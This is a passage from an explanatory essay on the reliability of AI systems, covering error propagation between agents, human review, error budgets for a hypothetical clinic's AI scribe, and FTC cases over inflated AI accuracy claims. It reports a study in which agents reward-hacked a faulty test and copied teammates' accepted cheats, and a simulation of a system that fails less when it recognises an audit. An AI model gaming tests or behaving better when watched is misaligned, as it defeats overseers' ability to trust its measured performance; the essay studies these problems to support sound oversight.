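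Exchanging reasoning can still help a weak model. In Sakib and Das's (2026) *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, the small model Phi-3 read Gemma 2's reasoning about cybersecurity questions, then corrected 20 of its own wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On networking questions, Gemma 2 did slightly worse after reading Phi-3's reasoning. Both models are old by late-2026 standards.

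An agent can't correct another model's answer unless it checks that answer. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions and access to a specialist astronomy model. The specialist was right 67% of the time, while the general model that ran the agent answered 97% correctly by itself. Yet the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored about 69% on average. In a medical version of the test, the agents used a weaker specialist in every run.

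The agents may have reasonably assumed that they were meant to use a specialist supplied with the task. An integrator can easily create the same situation by connecting a new general model to an older specialised tool. The integrator should compare the combination with the general model alone, because the agent probably won't do so.

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

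Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there cheated too. Warnings from honest agents were better at stopping cheating from spreading. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and two after a second.

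Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not carry over to other work. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, keeping rejected work out of the shared record would be an easy precaution.

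### The reviewer as a component

A person who approves outputs also has an error rate, as well as a workload and a cost. If reviewing an output takes time t, a share e of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, then

time per error caught = t / (e × d)

Suppose an integrator used Kohli's nine models and sent a person only the items on which the models disagreed, which were 681 of the 1,000. For the table, suppose also that each review takes two minutes, and that the person corrects 80% of the errors and never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

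| | Review everything | Review disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 1,000 | 681 |
| Hours of work | 33 | 23 |
| Errors before review | 280 | 280 |
| Errors left | 56 | 79 |

Reviewing only disagreements saves about a third of the work but leaves 23 more errors. The reviewer needs about seven minutes to catch an error among the disagreements and 28 minutes among the unanimous answers. Spending 28 minutes to catch one error may be too long if the error is a misfiled email but well worth it if the error is a wrong drug dose.

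As models improve, reviewers spend more time for each error they catch. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, the same reviewer would need more than four hours to catch one error, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A manager who sees four hours of work yield one correction will be tempted to shorten the reviews, which would lower that share further.

Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are now obsolete,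 but the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues fits the pattern, since physicians improved after seeing the model's advice but remained less accurate than the model alone.

In most of these experiments, the person had little information that the AI lacked. But a doctor who was in the room during a consultation heard things that an AI scribe may have missed, and can catch errors that a more accurate model working only from the transcript could not.

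### What makes a check independent

A check is independent to the extent that it fails on different cases from the component it checks. A second model that reads the same transcript with the same prompt offers little independence, even if another company made it.

A check is more useful when it draws on evidence the model didn't have. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with planted errors, a program that had the correct figures caught more of the false ones than GPT-4o did without the sources. Telling a model to check its work is less effective. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, the strongest instruction to verify raised the share of runs that checked against reference data from 19% to 22%, and about three-quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. Adding a tool that scored the answer against the correct solution roughly tripled the share that checked against reference data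 and improved the results. A clinic has no correct solution to score a note against, but it could compare each drug in the note with the patient's existing prescriptions.

A deterministic test, such as a program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit, always gives the same verdict on the same input. It doesn't share a language model's tendency to accept plausible sentences, but it catches only what its developer thought to test for. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) injected faults into a six-part AI system to measure how well automated checks worked. Quality checks between the parts caught 73% of silent drops in quality, and checks on meaning caught 81% of errors in outputs that looked valid. Strict rules about data types prevented 92% of failures in data exchange between parts.

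These figures come from one test system and describe different kinds of fault. An integrator therefore can't multiply the first two checks' miss rates, 27% and 19%, and claim that the two checks together miss only 5%. A deterministic test can also be consistently wrong, as when Vaid's faulty test failed every correct program.

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to try. A fairly small program called a proof checker verifies each step by fixed rules. An AI model can write the proof without anyone having to trust it, because the checker rejects invalid steps, even persuasive ones. A developer could prove, for example, that the clinic's ordering program never sends a dose above the limit in its table. The proof would not establish that the limit is right or that the doctor ordered the drug. Proving that the doctor ordered it would require a mathematical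 definition of a faithful summary of a conversation, which nobody has.

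## Error budgets for systems with AI components

Votes, checks and proofs remove only some of an AI system's errors, so the integrator has to decide how many of the rest to accept. An error budget sets in advance how much the system may fail in a given period, divides that allowance among the system's parts, and includes an agreed response for when the allowance runs out.

Engineers at Google developed the practice for online services. They start from a service level objective, a numerical target for how often a service must perform acceptably over a set period. The budget is what the objective leaves over:

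error budget = 1 − service level objective

A website with an objective of 99.9% availability may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Engineers can count requests instead of minutes. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with the same objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its error budget is 3,000 failed requests. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of that budget.

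Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the error budget as a way to settle a conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer releases because any release might break something. Without a budget, the outcome can depend on who negotiates better. Under the budget, developers may release what they like until it runs out. Releases then stop, and the company puts more work into testing and reliability. This gives developers a reason to be careful, since a bad release could block their next one. Google adds that the system works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

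Teams deliberately set the reliability objective below 100%. Each additional nine, such as moving from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes more effort than the last and helps users less. Somebody whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

### Targets, margins and contracts

A team that misses an accuracy target may do nothing except report the miss. An error budget needs both a target and a policy for what happens when the team misses it. Google warns that an objective without such a policy becomes just another figure in a report.

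A safety margin is spare capacity that nobody plans to use. A lift certified for ten people has cables that could hold many more, but the owner still shouldn't let in an eleventh. Google's developers, by contrast, can spend their error budget on risky releases.

A service contract is a promise to customers, usually with penalties if the company breaks it. Companies often hold themselves to a stricter objective than they promise. In an example from a Google white paper, the internal objective is 99.5% and the contract guarantees 99%. With this margin, engineers find out about a problem before the company owes anyone money.

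Precision engineers used the term "error budget" before software engineers did, in a different sense. For a machine tool that must cut metal to within 10 micrometres, the designer lists the sources of error, such as heat, vibration and wear, and gives each a share of the 10. If there are four equal errors that could all push the cut in the same direction, each can be at most 2.5 micrometres. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the designer can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. Each can then be up to 5 micrometres, because √(4 × 5²) = 10.

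An AI pipeline needs a limit on errors over time, like Google's, and a division of the allowed error among its parts, like a precision engineer's. It can't use the engineer's square-root rule for combining errors, because a wrong diagnosis doesn't offset a wrong dose the way a cut too far left can offset one too far right. The parts are also harder to separate than those of a machine. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) splits a total risk budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models, but cautions that the three are not causally independent.

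### Setting a limit for the clinic

Without corrections, the hypothetical clinic's four programs cause an error that changes a code or an order in 13.3% of consultations. Suppose the clinic sees 2,000 patients a month and wants to keep harmful notes to 1% or less.

The clinic first has to define a harmful note precisely enough that two people reading the same note would usually agree on whether it is harmful. One definition is a note with an error that could seriously injure the patient if someone acted on it, whether the error is in the note itself or in a code or order that results from it. The clinic should add examples of borderline cases, because small changes in grading instructions can make a very large difference, as they did in the study of three commercial scribes.

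Sorting failures by severity keeps a misspelt street name from using up the same budget as an invented drug. The clinic might have one limit for harmful notes, a looser one for errors that cost staff time, and none for dropped "ums". The limit can also depend on what the system does. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes four classes of use, with limits per 1,000 requests:

| Class | Limit | Examples |
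|---|---|---|
| Critical decisions | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filings |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service, product recommendations |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Document search, help with code review |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes, research assistants |

Bajaj relates the strictest limit to financial regulation and the EU's AI Act. The limits are still round numbers that somebody chose, and a clinic would need its own reasons for choosing 1%. A good starting point is the error rate of notes that doctors write by hand, graded the same way. A 1% limit is demanding compared with results from 2024, when physicians in California saw a potentially serious error in 5.3% of an AI scribe's drafts.

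The clinic could also compare the cost of a stricter limit with its benefit. *Embracing Risk* does this for a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in about $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that. For the clinic, lowering the limit from 1% to 0.5% would avoid ten harmful notes a month, but the value of avoiding them can't be calculated from sales.

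The limit applies to the clinic's own operational profile. If 5% of its consultations go through an interpreter, the clinic can oversample them to learn more about them, as long as they get only 5% of the weight in the overall rate.

### Dividing the limit among the stages

Suppose 2% of coding errors and 10% of the other programs' errors are harmful. The coding rate is lower because most wrong codes affect the bill, not the patient. The table gives harmful notes per 1,000 consultations, each attributed to the program where the error began.

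| Stage | Harmful now | Equal budget | Harmful with dose check | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Summarise | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Code | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Enter orders | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The clinic first gives each stage a quarter of the limit, or 0.25%. The summariser makes nearly twice as many errors as its share allows, while the coding program makes far fewer than its share allows. Moving some of the coding program's budget to the summariser is sensible, but it prevents no errors, so the total would still be 10.3, which is over the limit. The clinic therefore adds a check that rejects implausible doses and halves the number of harmful orders. With the revised budgets, every stage is within its allowance, although the total of 9.0 leaves little room for a month with more errors than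 usual.

The overall error rate can't exceed the sum of the stages' error rates, so the clinic will meet its 1% limit if every stage stays within its budget on the inputs it actually receives.

To tell which stage caused an error, the clinic also needs to keep the recording, transcript, note, codes and orders for at least a sample of consultations, and have someone find the first of these in which the harmful error appears. A clinic that deletes its recordings could not attribute any errors to the transcriber.

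### Sampling and grading

*Implementing SLOs* suggests two ways to measure whether a data pipeline gives correct results. One is to feed in data whose correct output is already known. The other is to sample real cases and work out the right answers by a separate, usually more expensive method. The clinic could use scripted consultations with actors for the first and have people listen to recordings of real consultations for the second. The clinic can easily rerun the scripted consultations after every software change, but they may be less difficult for the software than real ones.

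By the 3/n rule, the clinic needs about 1,200 consecutive consultations without a harmful error from a given stage to support a limit of 0.25% for that stage. Graders can use the same 1,200 consultations for all four stages if they examine each program's output, which takes 200 hours at ten minutes per consultation. Supporting the 1% limit for the whole pipeline takes only about 300 consecutive consultations without a harmful error.

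Requiring a sample with no harmful errors is a strict test. The transcriber in the table causes harm in 0.2% of consultations, which is within its budget, but it has only a 9% chance of completing 1,200 consultations without a harmful error. I think most clinics would do better to apply a statistical test to the whole pipeline and use the counts from each stage mainly to find where the errors come from.

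An AI grader would make larger samples affordable, but it makes mistakes of its own. If e is the true error rate, s the share of errors that the grader catches, and a the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, then the share f that it flags is

f = se + a(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose the grader flags 4% of outputs, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. The true error rate is then (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. Among 1,000 outputs, about 26 contain an error. The grader catches about 21 of these, misses about 5, and wrongly flags about 19 good outputs. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

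The correction depends heavily on a. If the grader flags 1.5% of good notes, the estimate rises to 3.2%, and if it flags 2.5%, the estimate falls to 1.9%. For a limit of 1%, this grader is barely usable. It would flag 2% of notes from a perfect pipeline and about 2.8% from a pipeline exactly at the limit, so the clinic would have to detect a difference of less than a percentage point. People could instead recheck every flagged note to remove most of the false alarms, and recheck a random sample of the unflagged notes to estimate how much the grader misses. The clinic also has to measure s and a on its own notes, because the grader's published accuracy may be overstated, like any other accuracy claim.

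### When the budget runs out

Google usually stops releases when a service exceeds its error budget. This makes sense for a website because, according to *Implementing SLOs*, changes are the main source of outages. An AI scribe can keep making harmful errors without a new release, so a freeze might leave its error rate unchanged. When the scribe exceeds its budget, the clinic has to change how it uses the model.

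*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents in companies. Its budget is the number of decisions multiplied by one minus the objective. Invented actions, policy breaches and excessive costs count against the budget, along with ordinary failures. An agent may do more on its own while plenty of budget remains. As the budget shrinks, people review more of the agent's decisions, and once it is gone, the agent gets no new responsibilities until the budget recovers.

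The clinic might agree that when it has used half of its monthly budget of 20 harmful notes, a nurse will check every drug order against the recording. When it has used all 20, doctors will write notes themselves until the clinic has found the cause. Because the clinic grades only a sample, it has to estimate how much of the budget it has used. If it grades 300 of the 2,000 notes, each harmful note it finds represents between six and seven among all the notes. The clinic should agree on these rules in advance, before anyone has a reason to defend a particular program or to avoid a month of writing notes.

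### Budgets that organisations have published

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, sets an availability target of 99.95% in its *Engineering Error Budgets*, which allows each product team 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A team that exceeds this budget must put reliability ahead of new features, and after three months in a row it may face further restrictions. Teams can apply for temporary exceptions, and one team currently has a target of 99.79%. GitLab counts server errors, failed background jobs and slow responses, so a quick reply containing a wrong answer would not count against a team's budget.

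Budgets for AI services often have the same gap. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a talk on the AI platform at the financial-data company Bloomberg, names the correctness of a model's output as a key issue, but its example objectives cover speed and server errors. One requires the first piece of a reply to arrive within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests over a day.

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, gets a little closer to measuring answers. One of its features uses a language model to turn plain-English questions into database queries, and the feature's objective is to produce a valid query 95% of the time. Some of the failures were replies cut off by a length limit, which was easy to fix. But "valid" only means that the database can run the query. A query for the slowest pages would be valid even if the customer had asked about the slowest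 users.

Wikipedia has had a public limit on wrong outputs since at least 2010. ClueBot NG uses a neural network to find vandalism and undo it. In a discussion in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a contributor explained that the bot's false positive rate was set at 0.25%, and that people had generally accepted this rate in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism. A stricter setting would have wrongly undone fewer good edits but let more vandalism through. The limit isn't a full error budget, because it has no set period or stated response to exceeding it. It is also easier to accept than a limit on wrong doses, because anyone can restore a Wikipedia edit.

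No company seems to have published a full error budget for wrong answers from a language model. Some may keep theirs private because customers could read a published limit of 1% as a promise that 1% of answers will be wrong.

### Stage budgets with a statistical guarantee

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CompCRC, a formal procedure for dividing an error budget among the stages of a cascade. In a cascade, a cheap model tries each question first. If its confidence is above a set threshold, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise the question passes to a more expensive model and then, if necessary, to a third.

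Each stage's budget limits the share of all questions that the stage accepts and gets wrong. If a stage accepts ten questions out of 100 and gets two wrong, its error rate on accepted questions is 20%, but it uses 2 percentage points of the system's error budget. At most one stage accepts each question, so the stages' shares add up exactly to the system's total error rate. In the clinic, where every consultation goes through every program, the sum is only an upper limit on that total.

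CompCRC uses one set of questions to work out several possible combinations of budgets and thresholds, and another to choose the combination that gives the most accuracy for its cost. It then tests each stage on fresh questions. A stage passes if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

where m is the number of wrong answers it accepted, n is the number of test questions and b is its budget. Adding 1 to both numbers treats the next question as if it had already gone wrong, which guards against a lucky small sample. If any stage fails, the system doesn't use the cascade and switches to a fallback chosen in advance.

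CompCRC guarantees that the whole procedure's expected rate of accepted errors stays within the total budget, even if the stages' errors are correlated. This is weaker than the clinic might assume, because the expected rate is an average over all the tests that could have happened, including those in which the cascade failed and never ran. It doesn't give 95% confidence in the particular cascade that passed. A stage with a budget of 0.25% would pass with 399 clean samples instead of 1,200, but 399 show with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.75%.

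Sun and colleagues tested CompCRC on a cascade of three fairly small models, using exam questions, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. Their main comparison allowed a total error budget of 45%, and the smallest budgets that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%. These budgets are too large for a clinic, so the experiment shows how the procedure works but not that it can make a system safe. The middle model alone was also cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks. On the mathematics questions, it got 86.7% right, compared with 75.3% for the cascade.

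The stage tests found problems that a check of total error would have missed. On the mathematics questions, with a budget of 25%, the system's errors added up to about 18%, but the cascade failed because the last model contributed 3.12%, above its allowance of 3.07%. An integrator would know which model to examine, but might question whether to reject a whole system over 0.05 percentage points.

CompCRC's guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, but its results on the exam questions cast some doubt on this. The accepted errors came to about 40% in the stage tests but 17% in the final test, a gap far too large to be chance if both sets of questions came from the same mix. The final questions were easier. If they had been harder by the same amount, the system could have exceeded its error budget after passing every test.

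### A claim that expires

The clinic can choose its own input mix and do its own grading, but a regulator or customer relying on a company's figures has to worry that the company will choose the inputs and grading that make its system look best. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a "conformance claim" for this situation. The claim states, with a given level of confidence, that a fixed version of a system fails less often than some threshold on a declared mix of inputs. It is valid until a given date and names the fallback that takes over if the claim expires, the system changes or monitoring raises an alarm.

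In deVadoss's simulations, the threshold is a 5% failure rate, and a system passes an audit of 400 cases if it fails no more than 11. A company can cheat by declaring an easier mix of cases than it really handles. When the true failure rate was too high, the chance of passing rose from 0.2% under an honest declaration to 46% when companies chose the most favourable mix available. Penalising the gap between the declared mix and the real traffic brought the chance back to 0.2%, provided the penalty was large compared with the company's gain from passing.

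A system might also behave better when it recognises an audit. Suppose its true failure rate is 6%, it recognises every audit case, and it fails 60% less often on those cases. It would then pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time. To prevent this, an auditor can choose a random sample of real cases in advance and keep the choice secret until the system has handled them. Nothing then sets the audited cases apart, so the system can't treat them differently, and its chance of passing falls to 0.2%.

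All of deVadoss's evidence comes from simulations. They involve no language model or real company, and they leave out mistakes by graders and differences in severity. I don't think this matters much for the main results, which follow from the arithmetic, but the simulations don't show whether anyone could run such audits in practice. An independent auditor would need access to real traffic, which in a clinic means patients' records.

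### Wrong answers don't announce themselves

An AI medical scribe that invents a drug doesn't trigger an alert, so its error budget can look untouched while patients are harmed. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems and judged 53% of them silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share is probably higher, because failures that nobody notices don't become public incidents.

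This objection is right about budgets that count only what software can detect, which includes most of the published ones. Random sampling addresses it, but slowly. Suppose the clinic grades 300 notes a month. At a true rate of 1%, it will find three harmful notes on average. If it sets an alarm to go off at six, it will get a false alarm in about one month in twelve. If the rate doubles to 2%, the alarm will still not go off in nearly half of all months. Until it does, about 40 harmful notes will go out each month.

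The clinic can react faster by watching signals that are easier to collect between samples, such as how often pharmacists query its orders or how much doctors rewrite the drafts. These signals don't measure harm, and doctors who trust the scribe more will rewrite less. The signals can be a reason to grade more notes that week, but they shouldn't replace the random sample.

### Averages and rare disasters

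A system can stay within its error budget, or have good average accuracy, and still serve a small group badly. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases passes this system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 cases almost always does, because the overall failure rate is below 5% and a larger audit confirms this more reliably. A guarantee for the small group would take about 31,200 cases drawn at random from all users, or 312 drawn from the group itself. An integrator that knows which groups to worry about can therefore check them with far fewer cases by sampling them separately.

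Weighting failures by severity causes a similar problem. Bajaj counts a critical failure as three points, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as half a point, so six low-severity failures use as much of the budget as one critical failure. In one example, a lender's AI system handles 100,000 credit requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. That is five points, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the strictest budget. (Bajaj's table gives 50%, apparently by mistake, along with a warning.) Under the formula, the lender could have 33 critical failures every month and stay within budget. Separate limits for each level of severity would prevent this, because having few minor failures would no longer leave room for more critical ones.

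Some failures are too serious for any error budget. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets suited simple web services, but that Google's products now risk losses, such as privacy breaches, that call for "error budgets of zero". *Embracing Risk* had already made a similar exception. If an address book sometimes fails to load a profile picture, engineers fix it in the ordinary way, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider taking the whole service down.

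A budget of zero can't be checked by sampling, since no number of error-free samples can prove that a rate is zero. Falzone and Treynor Sloss instead use a method from safety engineering to identify which actions would be dangerous and how the system could come to take them. They applied it to a program that reduces a service's computing allowance when the service seems to need less. The dangerous action is cutting the allowance below what the service needs, which the program would do if it received a usage figure that was too low. This happened in 2021. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but no one was told about it, and the cut caused a major outage.

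Every part of that program could have been within an error budget until the day of the outage. For the clinic, the same method would start with an action such as ordering a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The clinic would block that order in ordinary software, regardless of what is in the note, and make sure the software receives the complete allergy list. The clinic can use error budgets for the errors that remain.

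### Whether a budget permits harm

A limit of 1% means the clinic will accept up to 20 harmful notes a month, which can sound to a patient like permission to injure 20 people.

The usual defence is that the clinic accepts some number of harmful notes whether or not it writes the number down. If it has no limit, it may be accepting 50 without knowing. A written limit gives patients and inspectors something to object to, and it doesn't excuse any individual error. The clinic must still correct each harmful note it finds and tell the patient, even if the budget is nearly full. I find this convincing, but it doesn't justify everything in Google's version.

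*Embracing Risk* describes Google's availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A service that does much better than its target is missing chances to add features or cut costs, so unspent budget is a reason to take more risk. This is reasonable when the people who put up with the outages also get the features. In the clinic, the scribe mostly saves doctors time, while the patients suffer the injuries. The clinic should therefore treat 1% purely as a ceiling and lower it when it can. If it has only five harmful notes in a month, it shouldn't look for ways to spend the other 15.

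For the same reason, it matters who sets the error limit. Bajaj wants the legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams to choose a system's risk class together, but none of those teams represents the people affected by the errors. A clinic could at least show its proposed limit to a patients' group before adopting it.

### Models that change without notice

Evidence that a system is within its budget applies to the version the integrator tested. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) points out that a provider's update can abruptly change the quality of a model's answers and make earlier calibration unreliable. Bajaj cites reports from March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently without any announcement. The change came to light after about a week, through posts on a developer forum.

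Integrators can reduce this problem by asking the vendor for a fixed model version, if one is available, and by running the same set of known cases every day. A sudden change in the answers is a sign that something has changed, even if the version number is the same. deVadoss's conformance claim lapses automatically when the recorded version changes, but not when a change goes unrecorded.

If the clinic grades 300 notes a month, retesting a stage takes four months, because it takes 1,200 samples to support the stage's 0.25% error budget. The vendor may well release another update before then. Old results are still some evidence about a slightly changed model, though nobody can say in general how much.

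Frequent retesting also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated systems that were retested 24 times, with 70% of versions comfortably within the limit and the rest exactly on it, which counted as unacceptable. When every test used the same standard, 94% of the good versions passed, but at least one unacceptable version also passed in 23% of the simulated histories. Making each test twice as strict as the last cut this to 1%, but only 21% of the good versions passed. A compromise borrowed from statistics, which restores some leniency after each pass, let through 92% of the good versions. It limits the proportion of approvals that are mistaken rather than trying to prevent them all.

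These problems don't rule out an error budget. Google counts failures against a service's budget even when a network outage caused them, because users suffer either way. A clinic can likewise count failures caused by a vendor's updates against its own budget. If those updates keep using up the budget, the clinic can see a burden that the vendor's price doesn't reflect.

### The cost of the fallback

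When an error budget runs out and people take over from the model, the count of AI failures drops at once. But people cost money, take time and make mistakes too, so the change can look like success even if it has made things worse.

In deVadoss's simulation of this problem, a system handles 2,000 tasks, and halfway through its failure rate jumps from 2% to 20%. With monitoring, a fallback that fails 1% of the time takes over soon after the jump, and the average number of failures falls from 220 to 41. Switching is worthwhile if handling a task with the fallback costs less than about a fifth of what a failure costs. Above that, the organisation is better off leaving the faulty system running. Counting only failures would make switching look worthwhile in both cases.

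CompCRC has a related gap because it counts every fallback answer as zero risk, even when the answer is wrong. This hardly affected the published results, because the cascade used a fallback for only three of the 900 questions in the final tests. But a cascade that failed its stage tests and was replaced entirely would score zero risk, however bad its replacement was.

Suppose the clinic's scribe has deteriorated until 1.5% of its notes are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the notes doctors write by hand. Switching back to handwritten notes would avoid ten harmful notes per 1,000. If each handwritten note takes a doctor five extra minutes, those 1,000 notes would take 83 more hours, or about eight hours for each harmful note avoided. Most people would probably think that worth it to prevent serious injuries, but in those 83 hours the doctors could have seen about 250 more patients at 20 minutes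 each, some of whom may be seriously ill. If 1.5% of the doctors' own notes were also harmful, the clinic would give up those appointments without reducing the number of harmful notes. It can learn the doctors' rate only by grading handwritten notes by the same definition, preferably before it needs to rely on them.

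## Who answers for an accuracy claim

An error budget sets how many harmful notes a clinic will accept, but not who pays when one of them injures a patient. The model's vendor may have published a flattering accuracy figure, the maker of the AI scribe may have repeated it, and a doctor may have signed the note without reading it. Who pays depends partly on whether the law treats the figure as a promise and partly on the contracts between these parties.

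### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. In its policy statement on this substantiation rule, the FTC (1984) reasons that people would rely less on a claim if they knew the seller had no good grounds for it. A vendor that advertises 98% accuracy without any evidence breaks the rule even if later tests confirm the figure, though those tests might persuade the FTC not to bring a case.

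The evidence a seller needs depends on the consequences of a false claim, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider enough, among other things. A vendor whose scribe records drug doses therefore needs better evidence than one whose software sorts emails.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had posted it online with their test results. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text.

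The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, which was closer to what Workado's customers submitted. Its best overall accuracy there was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC itself mixed up these two measures in its April 2025 press release. It gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss".

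If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model did much better than a coin on the human ones:

| | AI texts flagged, of 1,000 | Human texts flagged, of 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 532 | 42 | 74.5% |
| A coin toss | 500 | 500 | 50% |

That difference would matter to a student accused of cheating, but the tool would still be poor grounds for an accusation. In a school where AI wrote 5% of the essays, honest students would have written about 60% of the flagged ones. The FTC didn't need the coin-toss comparison to make its case, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3% and the students' results were public.

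Workado, an integrator, presented someone else's test result as its own accuracy claim. The students had published the weak results along with the strong ones, and the FTC's complaint named only Workado. A scribe maker that advertised OpenAI's figures for Whisper as its own product's accuracy would be in a similar position, especially as OpenAI had told developers to test the model in their own setting.

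The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", such as objective tests run by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. Workado must also keep records of where its test data came from, how it avoided overlap with the training data, and why the test suits the product's expected uses.

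Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid nothing, as Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) points out, although each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. The order required Workado to email customers about the settlement but not to refund them, so customers who had paid $49 a month bore the loss from the false figure.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined because it thought requiring Workado to hold and keep evidence was enough. Workado can therefore still choose its own tests, which matters because the standards of evidence for AI accuracy claims are still developing, as Crowell & Moring note.

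### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, after an investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

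According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces denied breaking the state's consumer-protection law or misstating its hallucination rate. The settlement did not establish the true rate. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, Pieces also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

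By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries takes about 300,000 summaries in a row without one. At five minutes per summary, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's full-time work. An automated grader could do most of the checking, but the result would then depend on how many severe hallucinations the grader missed.

The figure also depends on what counts as "severe", since a company that counts only the worst errors can truthfully report a tiny rate. To address this, the agreement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also promised to ensure that hospital staff know how far to rely on its products. The agreement required no payment. It runs for five years but may end after one, according to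 The HIPAA Journal.

### American enforcement in 2026

Regulators stayed active in 2026, though mostly against cruder claims than these, and neither of the two cases below depended on a measured error rate. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly chose advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the FTC's allegations that the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. A proposed order against another company, Air AI, includes an $18 million judgment, largely over promises about how much its customers would earn.

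Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses. These claims must meet the same standards as claims made to consumers, so the standards also protect integrators as buyers. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use, so a model vendor that gave integrators a false accuracy sheet might be liable along with the integrators that reprinted it.

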